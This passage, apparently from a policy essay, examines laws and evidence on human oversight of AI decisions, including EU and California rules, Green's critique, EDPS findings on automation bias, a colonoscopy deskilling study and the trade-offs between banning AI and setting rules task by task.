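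These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

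California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The two kinds of error have unequal consequences, since a wrong refusal can harm a patient while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

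Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in effect since September 2025, lets each court ban generative AI. A court that doesn't ban it must adopt a policy that requires court staff to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct its errors. The policy also covers judges, except when they are deciding cases.

| Rule | Does it ban use? | Does it ban sole reliance? | Does it demand review? |
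|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, for significant decisions, with exceptions | Sometimes, if the person asks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Only for remote biometric identification | Systems must allow it |
| California's law on insurers | No | Yes, for judgments of medical necessity | Yes, by a licensed professional |
| California's court rule | Each court may | No | Yes, where a court allows AI |

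None of these provisions requires anyone to measure whether a person and the AI together decide better than either would alone.

### Whether people can do the job the rules give them

Green's survey found the same gap in earlier rules. Of his 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare, including the one in Allegheny County. He sorted them by what they ask of people:

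- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone.
- Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. Restrictions on fully automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision in those. Discretion helps only if officials overrule the algorithm in the right cases, and the bail judges mostly didn't. The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, but they suggest that people should understand the algorithm, be free to disagree with it, and weigh all the other evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

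Some official guidance could lower accuracy. European and British regulators have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as fully automated. But if an AI is right 95% of the time on two-option decisions, a person who follows less than 90% of its advice can't be more accurate than the AI. An official who disagreed more often just to satisfy a regulator would usually be rejecting correct advice.

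A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court contains a similar contradiction. The court let judges consider COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

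He also doubts that better training could solve the problem. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks them to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. That argument is weaker when staff have information the algorithm lacks, as the Allegheny screeners did. But a rule that puts a person in charge doesn't ensure that they have such information or use it.

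Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed careless investigators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use it. His examples show that officials use human oversight as a defence, but not how many agencies would have rejected a faulty tool without that defence.

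### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken or too optimistic:

- *About the technology:* the system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
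- *About people and machines together:* the output doesn't influence the person's judgment, and a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it. People have the authority to overrule the system and the controls to do so. Combining people and machines works better, explanations improve oversight, and oversight makes up for a system's faults.
- *About the people:* they know what to do, are able to do it and intend to protect those affected.

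In some of the examples, staff had only formal control over decisions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people demands to repay welfare benefits, many staff passed on automated debt notices without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume.

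More time and authority might have helped those workers, but the EDPS describes an experiment suggesting that freedom to disagree is not enough. The European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some got advice from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

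The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight fails. It recommends improving oversight rather than abandoning it. It wants people to have the information, time and power to intervene, and organisations to treat a system as automated whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

### The case for a uniform rule

Poor oversight is also an argument for a uniform rule. If staff can't tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, letting them choose when to rely on it gains nothing. The better rule is then a ban on relying on the AI if staff are more accurate, or full deference if the AI is, though Article 22 usually forbids full deference for significant decisions.

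Simple rules are also easier to enforce. An employer can often see from network records whether someone opened a chatbot, but not whether they gave its answer the right weight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the related problem of enforcing a legal duty to make people aware of automation bias. But staff can evade a ban by using their phones, much as some Italians used VPNs, and nobody can review AI work that they hide. A duty to verify is enforceable when others can detect the mistakes, as when a court looks up a citation and finds that the case doesn't exist.

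Someone also has to answer for the decision. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment can challenge a licensed doctor, who has a professional duty and can lose their licence. This is a reason to name a responsible person even if doing so doesn't improve accuracy. But as the Detroit case shows, the person nearest the decision may have had no say in choosing the system, so a rule could also hold responsible the manager who approved the system.

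Another concern is that everyone who uses the same model may repeat its mistakes. Suppose an applicant is suitable for five jobs, and each employer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000. If all five follow the same model and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, so a study that measured only accuracy would not show the difference.

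A ban on AI would prevent these shared errors, but so might using different models or having someone who hasn't seen the AI's verdict review rejected applicants. Shared errors also have one advantage, since a supplier can correct them for everyone at once.

### Whether skills fade

People who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had AI, the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

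The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

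The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have found less. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, or the workload or the patients may have changed.

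If the loss of skill is real, occasional practice may not prevent it, because these doctors were still doing almost half their examinations without AI. The study was too short to show whether skills recover, and it included no trainees, who might never acquire the skill. A hospital worried about this could reserve some training for unaided work without banning the tool for everyone. But if the AI failed, or a new rule withdrew it, patients would depend on skills that the doctors might have lost.

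### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify both an algorithm and the form of human oversight before using either. He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide everything or to reject them all.

The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Green gives police facial recognition as an example. The agency would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has performed in open and rigorous tests.

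| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must show that they work well together. Green suggests quick laboratory tests with members of the public, followed by tests with the professionals who would use the system. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring when staff overrule it. The agency would also have to publish its case for the algorithm and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval before they use surveillance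 technology.

This would test an assumption about human oversight, but the results could mislead. The radiologists gave too little weight to AI, while the amateur fact-checkers gave too much to their own evidence, so a design that works for the public may fail with professionals. Green would start with the public to save time, but the agency should give more weight to the professionals' results.

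Green's default is more questionable because an agency must show that an algorithm works before using it, but can let unaided officials carry on without any test. If the officials are much less accurate than the algorithm, every month of delay leaves people with more wrong decisions. Green replies that an agency that turns down an algorithm needn't keep the old process, since it can reform it in other ways. Still, an agency that measured its staff's accuracy in the same test would know how many extra errors the delay was causing.

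### How much models differ

A rule for all AI also ignores large differences between models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of replying "I don't know" when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

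These percentages cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so they aren't overall error rates. If two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% guessing rate gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions. The one with a 4% rate gives about one wrong answer and declines 29.

About 20% of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with less than 2% of the second's. The break-even bar for a general warning would be about 4 for the first model and 58 for the second. An organisation that put the same warning on both would be asking people to distrust the second model's answers, which are almost always right.

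Real models also differ in how many questions they get right, and one that guesses more may also have learned more facts. Artificial Analysis also ran some of them at different effort settings. A factual quiz can't show which model would sort benefit claims best, but it does show that people can predict little about how one leading model will behave from a test of another.

### A ban compared with rules for each task

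In an invented example, an office handles three kinds of task in equal numbers and has tested its staff and an AI on each.

| Task | Staff alone | AI alone | Rule after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying dates from forms | 95% | 98% | AI |
| Sorting enquiries by subject | 75% | 90% | AI |
| Judging whether a family is in hardship | 80% | 65% | Staff |
| Average accuracy | 83.3% | 84.3% | 89.3% |

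A uniform ban gives 83.3% accuracy and full deference gives 84.3%, so the choice between them hardly matters. Choosing separately for each task is 6 points more accurate than a ban, which means 300 more correct decisions a year if the office makes 5,000. But the law might require a person to make some decisions whatever the tests showed, and the office would have to comply.

If staff spend ten minutes on each of 300 test cases per task, the three tests take 150 hours, or half an hour for each extra right decision in the first year. If the supplier replaced the model so often that the office had to repeat the tests four times a year, each extra right decision would take two hours. Two hours may be worth spending to get a decision about someone's benefits right, but not to avoid misfiling an enquiry.

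The office can keep its old cases and their outcomes and test a new model on them, which takes little staff time. This is enough when the AI decides alone. When staff decide with its advice, the office also has to find out how they respond to the new model, because a change in tone or confidence could alter how often they follow it. Old cases also become less useful as the office's work changes.

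An office that makes 300 decisions a year would make 18 more correct decisions a year, but would need three years to collect the 900 test cases. It might do better to use results from a larger office with similar cases, or to forbid the AI for difficult decisions and allow it for those that staff can check quickly. Testing is also slow when outcomes take years to appear, as with reoffending, and impossible when nobody ever learns the right answer.

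Rules for each task are also harder to follow than a ban, because staff have to recognise which task they are doing. A message that looks like a routine enquiry may describe a family in hardship. An office could make this easier by building the approved uses into its software instead of giving everyone a general chatbot and a list of permitted tasks.

A temporary ban can be reasonable while an office tests a new model, especially if mistakes would be hard to reverse. In the example, a three-month wait would mean about 75 fewer right decisions. That number keeps growing if the ban has no end date and nobody is assigned to run the test.
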